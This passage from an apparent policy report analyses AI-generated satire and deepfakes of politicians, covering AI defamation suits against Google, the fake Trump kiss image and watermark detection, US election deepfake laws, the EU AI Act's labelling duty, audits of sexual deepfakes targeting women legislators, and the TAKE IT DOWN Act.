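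The Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a similar case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, in July 2026. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, listed 22 false statements by Google's AI, including that he had sexually assaulted women and had a criminal record. Google argued that he hadn't shown who received the statements, that its disclaimers warned users, and that he had no evidence of actual malice. Judge Meghan Adams ruled that his claims only had to be possible at this stage, and that she couldn't judge the disclaimers without knowing which ones users had seen.

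Some of Starbuck's evidence is poor. He relies on chatbot output stating that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against him. The chatbot could have made up the number of users, just as it can make up a criminal record. Adams allowed the claim only because no one had yet examined it.

Starbuck's stronger argument is that he wrote to Google's legal department about the problem twice before the 22 statements appeared. Actual malice has to exist in the mind of a person responsible for the publication, and no employee reads each answer before a user sees it. But if the responsible employees knew that the AI was repeating specific false claims and did nothing, he may be able to prove actual malice.

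If this argument succeeds, it could hurt satire. Suppose Venn complains to a provider about the envelope picture, and another user requests the same scene the next day. The provider now knows the accusation is false. Its safest response is to refuse every picture of Venn with money, including the handbag cartoon, or every picture of Venn.

Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over its chatbot. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of another suit against Google proceed. The plaintiff, the author James Keene, alleges that the AI summaries above Google's search results described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. He filed an amended complaint in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), but has not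 yet proved his claims.

*Nobody needs AI to search the Internet, court says* (Belanger, 2026) reported in June that a German court had held Google liable for summaries that wrongly linked two publishers to scams. UTS (2026) describes the ruling as preliminary and says a temporary injunction stops Google from repeating the claims.

None of these cases decides who is liable when a user invents the lie and a model only illustrates it. Starbuck's case has not even resolved whether AI output can defame someone, because Google assumed for the sake of argument that it could.

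### Sexual images that nobody believes

Defamation law works fairly well for the envelope picture because the harm comes from people believing it. A faked nude often does harm whether or not people believe it. The nude of Venn labelled "AI fake" humiliates her without conveying anything false, so she has no good claim for defamation or false light. A provider that used defamation as its test would have to allow the picture as long as the label stayed on.

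A claim for emotional distress may not help Venn either. *Falwell* requires a public figure to show a false statement of fact, and because of the label, the image doesn't make one. A court could distinguish the two cases, since Rehnquist was protecting caricature and a realistic nude of her is a poor example of caricature. But he also doubted that courts could draw such a line in a principled way.

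Even when viewers believe the nude is real, defamation law doesn't fit the harm well. Venn would have to argue that posing naked would make decent people think less of her, which she may not believe and shouldn't have to say. If an ex-partner leaked a genuine photograph, she would have no defamation claim, because the picture would be true. In both cases, her real objection is that she never agreed to be seen this way.

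Charleston and Smith had the same objection. Millions of people could see their faces on those bodies, but the newspaper won because it had admitted in the article that the actors knew nothing about the images.

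## Realistic fakes, labels and election laws

In a defamation case, a court considers what a reasonable viewer would believe. AI providers and legislators often use an easier test, whether the picture looks like a photograph, and the two tests can give different results.

### Looking real and being believed

In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo, a former governor then running for mayor of New York, released an AI-made campaign ad that showed him trading on the stock exchange, operating a subway train and washing windows high above the street. According to CJR, anyone who spends time online would recognise the scenes as AI. The footage was photorealistic, but hardly anyone would believe it was real.

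Readers can mistake satire for real news even without a realistic image. Much of the humour on the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical website, consists of invented news stories. Readers have believed some of them, and fact-checkers have examined them, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Whether people believe a fake image depends heavily on how plausible the scene is and what they already think of the person in it. A photorealistic Clara Venn riding a pipeline like a rodeo bull would fool nobody, but a dark, badly framed snapshot of her with the envelope might fool many people who had read about the donations. A ban on photorealistic politicians would block the harmless rodeo picture, and a filter that relied on image quality might miss the snapshot. OpenAI's rule against likenesses that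 "could confuse authenticity" is better because it focuses on deception, but it requires the model to predict what viewers will believe.

### A kiss that never happened

On 14 September 2026, two versions of a picture appeared online that seemed to show President Donald Trump kissing a woman on a golf course. Social media users identified her as Natalie Harp, a 35-year-old White House aide. Nover and Waldvogel (2026), in *REVEALED*, reported that both versions, one sharp and one blurred, were AI fakes. In the sharp version, the woman's hand had six fingers.

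Mykhailo Rohoza, an X user, posted the sharp version that evening and told the reporters that it had received more than 10 million views. Keith Edwards, a left-wing influencer, used it as the thumbnail for a YouTube video, with "WTF" printed over it, but never discussed it in the video. By Wednesday the White House was responding to the images, according to Raw Story's *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026). It told the Washington Post that the photo was clearly fake and blamed Democrats, although nobody has established who made it.

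Some viewers spotted the fake quickly, and one replied to a popular post with a close-up of the extra finger. A full investigation took until Thursday, when the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh published a nine-part thread explaining how he had checked both versions. OpenAI and Google put watermarks in the images their tools produce and let the public test for them. OpenAI's detector flagged the sharp version. Neither company's detector flagged the blurred one at first, but Sardarizadeh eventually found a copy that Google's did flag.

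Even then, he could not tell which version came first. Hany Farid, an expert on AI-generated images at Dartmouth College, thought the sharp one probably did and that somebody may have blurred it to hide its origin. But Rohoza said he had found a blurred copy on X and asked ChatGPT to brighten and enhance it, and that the six fingers were already in it. If he is right, the OpenAI watermark on the sharp version may come only from his editing.

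Provenance data can't always show whether a scene is real. The fact-checking site Snopes described the watermark as confirmation that someone had created *or edited* the image with OpenAI's tools, so a genuine photograph brightened in ChatGPT could carry the same mark. The sixth finger in the image of the kiss was better evidence that the scene was false. A missing watermark is also weak evidence that an image is genuine, because copying may have removed the mark or the image may have come from an open-weight model that never added one. A spokesperson for the detection company Reality Defender told CJR that metadata and watermarks often can't confirm whether someone has manipulated a video.

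Austin (2026), in *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral*, quotes a social media user, "Mr. Reagan", who found the blurred version "much more convincing". Austin thinks this is because the signs of AI are harder to see in it. This is a sensible judgement, but neither man gave figures for how many people believed each version. Making a fake less detailed can make it more deceptive, because blur hides errors such as an extra finger and makes the picture look like a snapshot taken from far away, which is how people might expect someone to photograph a secret kiss.

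Viewers also had reasons to find the scene plausible. Rozsa's *Trump in trouble* quotes the MS NOW columnist Kaivan Shroff, who pointed to recent reports about Harp's reverential letters to Trump and his gift of $45,000 to her and two other aides. Shroff also argued that many Americans would never read the correction or couldn't "unsee" the kiss. He may be right, but he cited no data on how the picture changed anyone's opinion of Trump.

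Rohoza said he had posted the picture as a joke. In the caption, he wrote that a photo like this would once have ended a career, and he mocked the "guardians of 'Christian family values'" for how he expected them to react. He was criticizing hypocrisy, so the post can fairly be called satire. But his point depends on the kiss being real, because nobody is a hypocrite for ignoring a kiss that never took place. The post was therefore both satirical and deceptive, and a prominent AI label would have ruined its argument. A label would barely weaken the picture of Venn riding the pipeline, since her critics' point doesn't depend on anyone believing she rode it.

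The picture also contained a false claim about Harp, who wasn't criticised in the caption. A provider that asks only whether the president is a fair target would overlook her.

### What the states tried to ban

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr. Reagan", made a fake campaign ad for Kamala Harris. An AI copy of her voice said she was the Democratic candidate because Joe Biden had "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Elon Musk shared the video, and California soon passed two laws against election deepfakes. AB 2839 applied to people who distributed deepfakes, and AB 2655 to large platforms.

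AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered media that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It prohibited such media if they showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something that never happened and were "reasonably likely" to harm the person's reputation or electoral prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials and voting machines that could undermine confidence in a result. Anyone who received the material could sue. Parody was exempt only if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text, according to Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*.

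From February of each election year until the general election, Hawaii's Act 191 made it an offence to distribute a deceptive AI image of a candidate in reckless disregard of the risk of harming the candidate or changing how people voted. The Act had no separate exemption for parody, but a large disclaimer protected the sender. It also exempted companies that developed or supplied the technology used to make such media. If Venn had been a candidate there, the Act would have targeted the person who posted the fake envelope picture, not the company whose model generated it.

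Kohls and the Babylon Bee challenged California's AB 2839, and Judge John Mendez ruled for them in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The Bee then won its case against Hawaii on 30 January 2026, three days before Hawaii's Act was due to take effect for the year. Judge Shanlyn Park decided that case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reported.

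A third law, in Montana, prohibited campaign ads that used AI to misrepresent a candidate's position (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*) and required disclaimers on negative ads with AI content (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). Three candidates complained after a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. On 16 September 2026, while the fake kiss was still spreading, Judge Susan Watters stopped Montana from enforcing the law against the committee and its treasurer, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

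These flyers are a harder case than the Harris video. Adding a flag to a real photograph is a small, believable change that may mislead voters about what a candidate supports. A rule that separates satire from deception might well classify the flyers as deception. Watters found that the law was too broad for its purpose and so probably violated the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech. She therefore did not have to decide whether the flyers were satire or deception.

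All three judges accepted that a state has a compelling interest in protecting elections. They applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which requires a law to restrict no more speech than it must to serve that interest. Mendez objected that AB 2839 punished only fakes that hurt a candidate. A faked photograph of Venn comforting a pipeline worker's widow would have been legal, but one of her yawning at the funeral might not have been. He also found the standard of harm too vague, since a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders could help her with her supporters and hurt her with everyone else. When Mendez asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video, the lawyer took no position.

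Park found similar problems with Hawaii's Act 191. The state's lawyers conceded that it could apply to a private message seen by one person. She also observed that candidates would sue only over fakes that hurt them, so in practice the law would probably favour some viewpoints over others.

Park barred the state from enforcing Act 191 at all, while the orders in California and Montana protect only the people who sued. Another Californian who posts an unlabelled parody would have to persuade a judge to follow Mendez's reasoning.

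### "Kill the joke"

Mendez's most quoted sentence was that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke", which Park quoted five months later. One problem was that California's notice would often have filled the whole screen, leaving no room for the parody. Another was that a compelled notice makes a comedian deliver the state's message, whereas American courts presume that speakers know better than the government what they want to say.

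The Bee argued in its Hawaii lawsuit that satire and parody draw their power from "proximity to the original". Viewers enjoy a parody partly because they notice, a moment late, that something is wrong, and a notice in huge letters tells them before they can see it for themselves. Dawn O'Brien, who sued Hawaii together with the Bee, wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding up a sign, one reading "Free speech is cancelled" and another reading "Satire and parody require labels". She refused to add a disclaimer, and that was her decision to make, even though one would have made the second sign funnier.

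She also wanted to post an image of Trump endorsing Green, a Democrat. Someone who knows who both men are will see the joke, but a voter who doesn't follow politics may think the endorsement is real. The states wanted labels to prevent this kind of mistake.

The states replied that their laws left real parody alone, because neither law applied to an image that no reasonable person would take for an authentic record. A spokesperson for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told Fortune (2024) that satire remained "alive and well in California — even for those who miss the punchline". This argument is better than the rulings suggest, because it describes the difference between the rodeo picture and the envelope. But California had already argued that a voter could have believed the Harris video, which meant that its law covered at least some parody. Hawaii said the plaintiffs' planned posts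 were lawful but never promised not to prosecute the plaintiffs for them.

California also compared its notice to the disclosures that campaign laws require, such as who paid for an ad. Mendez rejected the comparison because satirists work in a creative setting, where compelled words intrude on the work itself. California then suggested keeping the notice but dropping the rule on letter size. Mendez refused because, with the rest of the law gone, satirists would have had to label their work but makers of humourless fakes would not.

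The objection is convincing against California's giant notice but weaker against labels in general. YouTube still hosts the Harris video, labelled as parody and as "altered or synthetic content", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. A short line beside a video probably spoils few jokes. *Hustler* chose to print a small disclaimer under its parody of Jerry Falwell, and readers still understood the joke. A private company can also require labels that a state can't, because the First Amendment restricts governments. These rulings wouldn't stop OpenAI from putting a visible mark on every realistic picture of Venn.

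### What the experts told the courts

The judges had to consider whether anything short of a ban would work, so both sides hired experts on political deepfakes. Hawaii's experts cited research that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media, confuse voters and make people dismiss real evidence. One of them, Alvarez, argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for corrections to catch up. He gave similar evidence for California.

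Lucas, the opposing expert in Hawaii, answered that written misinformation is also convincing, memorable and quick to spread. Lucas cited studies in which crowdsourced fact-checking, where ordinary users add corrections, reduced the spread of false posts and engagement with them. Lucas also thought that teaching people about media and politics would probably do more good than a ban. Alvarez agreed that better-informed people are more likely to recognise a political deepfake and less likely to believe it, but warned that teaching them would take more resources. Park replied that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency.

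This evidence is of limited use for writing rules about satire. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii summarised the experts' conclusions without giving sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear whether fact-checking stops most of the spread or a small part of it. The summary concerns deceptive fakes, so it leaves open how many people recognise AI satire without help, and it doesn't compare labelled with unlabelled parody. The claim that a label ruins the joke rests on the judges' reasoning and the comedians' experience, and nobody in the case appears to have tested it on an audience.

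The states also had little evidence of harm. Park noted that studies in the record did not clearly support the Hawaii legislature's claim linking deepfakes to electoral violence. California had a better example, the fake robocalls in Biden's voice that told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. But those calls were not satire, and Mendez suggested that a narrower law against lies about when, where or how to vote might be upheld.

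Users corrected the picture of the kiss within days, as Lucas would expect, but Alvarez wouldn't be surprised that one post still reached millions of people. View counts don't measure how many people believed the picture, or how many thought less of Trump after learning that it was fake. A picture may leave an impression that a correction doesn't remove, and a label can't be expected to undo ridicule that never depended on belief. This uncertainty is a reason for providers not to treat "we labelled it" as a complete answer to the person depicted.

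### Rules for platforms

AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block deceptive election content. Mendez struck it down in August 2025 on a different ground, that section 230 already protects platforms from liability for users' posts. X's lawyers, Cahill (2026), say he found that California had substituted its own judgement about permissible content for the platforms'. California asked a federal appeals court in January 2026 to restore the law. The Bee, Kohls and the video platform Rumble responded that the state had not shown that the targeted content had "ever deceived a single voter".

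Minnesota's law has fared better so far. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota*, from aiforlawyers, summarises it as making it a crime to knowingly distribute a deceptive deepfake in the 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, asked a court to suspend the law, and the court refused. An appeals court upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). It decided only that the lower court had not abused its discretion in denying emergency relief, and did not rule that the law is constitutional.

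X also sued Minnesota. In July 2025, a judge paused its constitutional claims to wait for Kohls's appeal but let its section 230 claim continue, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported. Judge Laura Provinzino later ruled that X lacked standing, the legal right to bring that claim. The law punishes only people who mean to influence an election, and she found no evidence that X ever spreads deepfakes with that purpose. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* quotes her calling X "agnostic" about its users' motives. X amended its challenge, and Minnesota has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

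Requiring intent makes a law narrower and easier to defend, but nearly useless against a company that spreads a fake without caring how it affects an election.

### Europe's lighter duty for satire

The European Union requires labels on deepfakes rather than banning them. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Article 50(4) requires "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system, to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content made or altered by AI that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

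The disclosure duty also covers satire, but it is lighter. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer only has to disclose that the work contains AI content, in a way that doesn't spoil it. A satirical programme could mention its fake footage of Venn in the credits instead of putting a warning over the footage. This largely answers the complaint about California's full-screen notice, though an American court might still object to compelling any disclosure.

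Under the Act, a work is "evidently" satirical only if viewers can tell that it's satire, which is a more sensible test than what the artist meant. A sketch in which Venn marries a pipeline qualifies easily. The envelope picture doesn't, even if its maker intended satire, because viewers can't tell. The duty in Article 50(4) doesn't apply to a cartoon that nobody could take for a real scene.

The duty to disclose could easily have missed both of the people known to have spread the fake kiss early. It has a large gap, because the Act doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If Rohoza had posted from the EU, he could have argued that enhancing a picture for a joke was a personal use. Edwards publishes professionally, but he says his team found the image online and did not alter it, so he might not count as having used an AI system to make it.

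The marking rule has critics too. In August 2026 Mike Masnick argued in Techdirt's *Deepfakes* that the EU was responding to a threat that had never really materialised, since people had correctly identified most AI-altered content. He expected the rule to harm those who use AI honestly, because a watermark shows only whether someone used AI, and people hostile to the technology can use it to attack anyone who did. His main example was Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text worldwide, including text that Claude had only tidied up, which the EU's code of practice did not require.

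His argument about honest users also applies to pictures. A cartoonist who asks a generator to clean up the background of her own drawing of Venn could get the same mark as someone who fakes a picture of a bribe. His claim that deepfakes aren't much of a problem looks weaker after the picture of the kiss, though it did not fool everyone and its critics exposed it within the week.

Masnick worries more about people who do something wrong on camera and then blame AI. Farid had a similar concern about the kiss, warning that once people distrust the visual record, "nothing has to be real". Suppose a reporter photographs Venn taking an envelope of cash, and an editor uses ChatGPT to brighten the picture. The watermark would then give Venn a technically accurate reason to call it an AI image.

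## Sexual deepfakes: who is targeted, the harm and the law

Viewers can learn from a label that Clara Venn never took the envelope, but a label helps her much less if the picture shows her naked, because they have still seen it. Nearly all politicians targeted by sexual deepfakes are women, and researchers have now counted those targeted in three sets of legislatures.

### What the audits counted

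The largest count is Shultz's September 2026 audit for the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. In July he searched 160 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women for the names of 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in all 27 EU countries. He used Google's search tools to avoid downloading any images. He found 138 women and nine men from 22 countries, or about one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men.

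After Shultz adjusted for age, migration background, seniority, political leaning and national law, women's odds of appearing were still 33 times those of men. The raw counts give almost the same ratio, so these factors explain very little of the gap. The exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on only nine men, and the true figure could plausibly be half or twice as large.

Shultz counted people "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, which is a broad category. Rochel's *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the search led directly to faked sexual images or videos of only 38 of the 147 politicians. Others appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to a nudification tool. Several of these pages also rated the women's bodies, according to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets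 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026). In further cases Shultz found a user's request for images, or just an entry that remained in Google's index after the page had gone. So the audit did not find hosted images of all 138 women. But eight of the nine men had only index entries that led nowhere, so the gap between women and men is even wider for material that people can find.

Shultz also searched for 100 invented names as a check. Seven matched real adult performers and the rest produced nothing. This is good evidence that the sites don't list every possible name, but it shows that a matching name alone doesn't prove that anyone has targeted a politician.

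A second audit, *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), searched 200 sites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found four men and 46 women, or one in six women members, from groups across the political spectrum. Only eight members, all women, had faked images online at the time, and 22 had gateway pages. The most common finding, for 37 members, was an index entry whose content had disappeared or may never have existed, since some sites use politicians' names just to attract search traffic.

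The audits found hosted images of roughly one in 35 women in the European Parliament and one in 50 in national parliaments. The difference is larger in the headline figures, where the rate for the European Parliament is more than twice as high. The second audit also searched more sites. Both audits could have missed many images, because a search by name can't find an image in a private chat, on somebody's computer or on a page that Google hasn't indexed.

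This work was modeled on *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, a 2024 study by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington research group where Shultz is lead researcher. The study reported 35,239 mentions of 26 members on eleven deepfake sites. Twenty-five of the 26 were women, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 congresswomen targeted by AI-generated sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared, compared with one in 386 men, and party made no significant difference. The researchers searched fewer sites than the European audits did and counted differently, so comparing the results can't show whether the problem has grown since. After the researchers told the members, the sites removed all or almost all the images of many of those members. The American Sunlight Project doubted that women without a politician's resources would get such a quick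 response.

In the September audit, women who were ministers or party leaders were more likely to appear than their junior colleagues, so an energy minister like Venn would face a higher risk than a backbencher. Exposure was no lower in countries with laws against deepfakes. But in preliminary results that Shultz published earlier in 2026, covering about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, seniority predicted little, and politicians in countries with explicit laws appeared less often. The September audit deserves more weight because it covered more people and many more sites. Neither study can settle whether laws deter anyone, because people can make images of ministers in other countries.

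### What the images do to the women in them

Neither European audit names the politicians it found, but some have spoken publicly. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament, asked reporters to imagine opening a laptop at work and finding nude photographs of themselves that they had never taken. She called it a horrible feeling, according to RTP's *"Sensação horrível". Cerca de 50 eurodeputados aparecem em pornografia "deepfake"* (2026). She had earlier told an Austrian news agency that someone had undressed her and other women against their will. The Dutch politician Suzanne Kröger called the September findings "really deeply disturbing" and said that such images were part of a larger pattern of intimidation of women in politics, Tech Times UK reported. She added that millions of women outside politics face the same abuse.

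Neither woman said people had believed the pictures. Schilling objected to what someone had done to her, and her objection would have been the same if every viewer had known the images were fake.

Some fear that sexual deepfakes will drive women out of politics or keep them from entering it. In an open letter, 119 members of the European Parliament wrote that every young woman considering a political career now has to expect to be targeted this way, Rochel reported. In The Parliament Magazine's *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU*, the legal scholar Clare McGlynn warned of "losing a generation of female leaders".

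The best-known figure comes from HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. Shultz and colleagues report its finding that 22 per cent of women in politics who had experienced digital violence had considered giving up political work completely. The figure covers every kind of digital violence, including threats and insults, so it doesn't show how much is due to sexual deepfakes. It also doesn't show how many of these women left politics. On the other hand, the survey leaves out women who saw what happened to others and decided not to stand for office, who are the open letter's main concern.

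Research on victims outside politics suggests that they withdraw. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, cite studies in which women retreated from online spaces for fear of harassment. A politician can hardly do the same, because she needs those spaces to reach voters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, concluded that faked intimate images are a well-documented harm but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. The evidence on politicians is similar. The audits are good evidence of who is targeted, but there is only weak evidence of how many women have left politics as a result.

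### Is the wrong in the lie or the lack of consent?

If the wrong in a sexual deepfake were its falsity, a truthful label would remove most of it. Three cases suggest that it wouldn't.

Defamation law gives Venn little help against an ex-partner who leaks a genuine nude photograph of her, or against a stranger who posts a fake one labelled "AI fake". The photograph is true and the labelled fake deceives nobody, but both men have wronged her because she didn't consent. A studio that creates a nude scene of an actress by computer with her consent hasn't wronged her, even though the audience may well take the body for hers. Consent, rather than falsity, therefore explains all three cases.

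The early face-swapping programs of the 2010s often produced unconvincing pictures, but Ding and colleagues note that these were still extremely harmful to the women in them. A fake can do further harm if people believe it. If Venn's constituents think she posed for the nude, she has to deal with their opinion of her as well as with the picture. A label may prevent that further harm, but it can do little else.

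One objection is that politicians don't consent to ridicule either. Venn never agreed to appear as a puppet. If lack of consent is enough to make a picture wrong, the puppet is as bad as the nude, and cartoonists need permission from the politicians they draw. OpenAI came close to this position in October 2025, when it said that public figures should ultimately control the use of their likeness in Sora.

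A journalist doesn't need Venn's permission to attack her pipeline decision, but does need it to enter her bedroom. Anyone who takes public office has to put up with other people's judgement of how she uses it, even when that judgement is cruel and unfair, but the office doesn't give the public any claim on her body. The principle should therefore be that nobody makes or shows a realistic sexual image of a real person who hasn't agreed to it. This is narrower than requiring consent for every picture.

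That version also assumes that people are entitled to control their sexual exposure even when they hold power. This assumption is easy to defend. The public would lose a good deal of criticism of Venn if she could veto cartoons, but almost none if she could veto nudes of herself, because voters don't need to see her naked to judge what she did about the pipeline.

The word "realistic" is harder to justify. Without it, the principle would forbid the ink drawing of Venn in bed with the pipeline executive, which makes the same point as the puppet. The best reason for treating the drawing differently is that its viewers know they are looking at an artist's comment, while viewers of a realistic nude have the experience of looking at her body. Realism matters even when nobody is fooled, because labeling an image as fake doesn't change what viewers see. But realism doesn't cleanly separate harmful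 images from satire. Crude face-swaps have hurt people even though they didn't look real, and some satire, such as *South Park*'s naked Trump, is both sexual and photorealistic.

Even if a man generates a nude image of Venn and keeps it to himself, the file can leak, and Venn has to trust a stranger to prevent that. He might claim to have done nothing worse than imagine Venn naked, which few people would want to outlaw. An AI provider can easily justify refusing him, because it can't check a promise of secrecy and would be making the nude itself. Legislators find the case harder, and American federal law and English law treat it differently.

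### The crime in the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The American answer is in U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which became law on 19 May 2025. It covers both genuine intimate images and faked ones, which it calls "digital forgeries". To convict a man of posting the nude of Venn, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that:

- he knowingly published it through an online service;
- it was a digital forgery of an identifiable person;
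- she hadn't consented to its publication;
- she hadn't voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- what it depicts is not a matter of public concern; and
- he intended to cause harm, or the picture caused her psychological, financial or reputational harm.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person depicted is a child. Someone who threatens to publish a forgery of an adult to frighten or extort them faces up to 18 months.

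The Act criminalizes publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes a deepfake nude and keeps it. It is unclear whether it covers someone who sends the image to one friend. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define "publish" and that courts may resolve such ambiguities in defendants' favor.

A digital forgery is an intimate image, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" could not distinguish from an authentic one. An intimate image here is one that shows nudity or sexual acts, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok made would fall outside the definition. The ink drawing of Venn and the executive would too, because nobody could mistake it for a photograph.

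The definition is less clear about labels. Someone who sees "AI fake" stamped across a nude can tell that it isn't authentic. If courts read "as a whole" to include the stamp, a person could escape prosecution by adding one. Courts could instead ask only whether the face and body look real. That reading fits the rest of the Act better, because the Act also covers psychological harm, which doesn't depend on anyone being deceived. But a defendant would certainly argue for the first reading, and might win. A caption underneath the picture would be a weaker defence, since the definition is about the image itself.

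The phrase "matter of public concern" seems to come from First Amendment law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has used it for speech about any subject of "political, social, or other concern to the community". Venn's approval of the pipeline is such a subject, but her naked body isn't, even though she is a minister.

A photorealistic picture of Venn in bed with the executive is a harder case. The man who posted it could argue that it depicts the closeness between a minister and the industry she regulates. Prosecutors could reply that it depicts a sexual act that never took place. The wording favours the prosecutors, because the Act's test is "what is depicted", not the point of the post. If courts accepted the defence, anyone could make a sexual deepfake of a minister lawful by including a lobbyist in it.

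The Act lists several exceptions, including police work, legal proceedings, medical treatment and good-faith reports of unlawful material, but none for satire, art or journalism. A satirist therefore has to rely on the definition of a forgery or on the public-concern element. Either is adequate for a cartoonist but gives little certainty to someone who works with realistic video.

### Removal within 48 hours

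The Act's rules for platforms took effect a year after its criminal provisions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces them. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to give people a way to report intimate images published without their consent, and to remove those images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The rules apply to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' own material, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. Email and internet access providers are exempt.

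Venn's request would need a signature, her contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a short statement that she believes in good faith that it isn't consensual. The duty is broader than the crime because she wouldn't have to show that the picture harmed her, and there is no exception for matters of public concern. But the duty is quite narrow when it comes to altered copies. Venn might have to report a cropped copy of the nude separately because it isn't identical to the original.

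There is some doubt about whether the removal duty covers fakes. The removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section treats those and digital forgeries in separate offences. The Congressional Research Service says a court could conclude that Congress meant only genuine images. But the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which is a good argument that platforms must remove both. The FTC has already warned companies that offer nudification tools, so it clearly takes the broader view.

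Civil liberties groups expect the duty to be bad for satire. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worries that people will use it to remove other lawful speech too, including journalism and political speech. The Act has no penalty for a request made in bad faith. It protects a platform that removes too much in good faith, but not one that leaves a picture up because it believes the request is abusive. With 48 hours to decide, a small site will usually find it safer to delete the picture.

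Critics of the Take It Down Act often quote President Trump, who told Congress in March 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself, too, if you don't mind," according to Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions*. Reason also objected that political appointees run the FTC and could use the law against companies the government dislikes. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, on Eric Goldman's blog, says some people thought Trump was referring to an AI-generated video of him kissing Elon Musk's feet, and argues that the law could cover such satire.

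That example is weak because kissing someone's feet involves no nudity and no sexual act as the Act defines it. Trump would have no valid claim, and a platform that knew the law could ignore his request. The critics have a stronger example in the drawing of Venn in bed with the executive, which is sexual and shows her recognisably without her consent. A small site would probably take it down rather than pay a lawyer to work out whether the removal duty covers drawings. Congress could easily have reduced this risk by limiting the duty to images that look authentic and penalising knowingly false requests.

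### Enforcement so far

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who sent women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images of them. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, publishing digital forgeries and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, according to Law360's *Ohio Man First To Be Convicted Under Anti-Revenge Porn Law* (2026). 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that he received 15 years in prison. Most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, since publishing a forgery of an adult carries at most two years.

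In May 2026, prosecutors in New York charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez with posting thousands of sexual deepfakes of actresses, singers, political figures and, in Hernandez's case, private individuals. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon alone published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, and that the albums were viewed millions of times.

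In June the government seized CFAKE.com and a related domain, its first such seizure under the Act. The sites held hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes, including some of heads of state and legislators, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. To issue the warrant, a judge had to find probable cause that the sites were violating the Act. Probable cause is a low standard, but the finding suggests that a sexual deepfake doesn't become a matter of public concern just because the woman in it is a head of state.

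The images were easier to remove than the search results pointing to them. Shultz and colleagues searched Google's index nearly four months later and still found results from CFAKE for ten members of the European Parliament.

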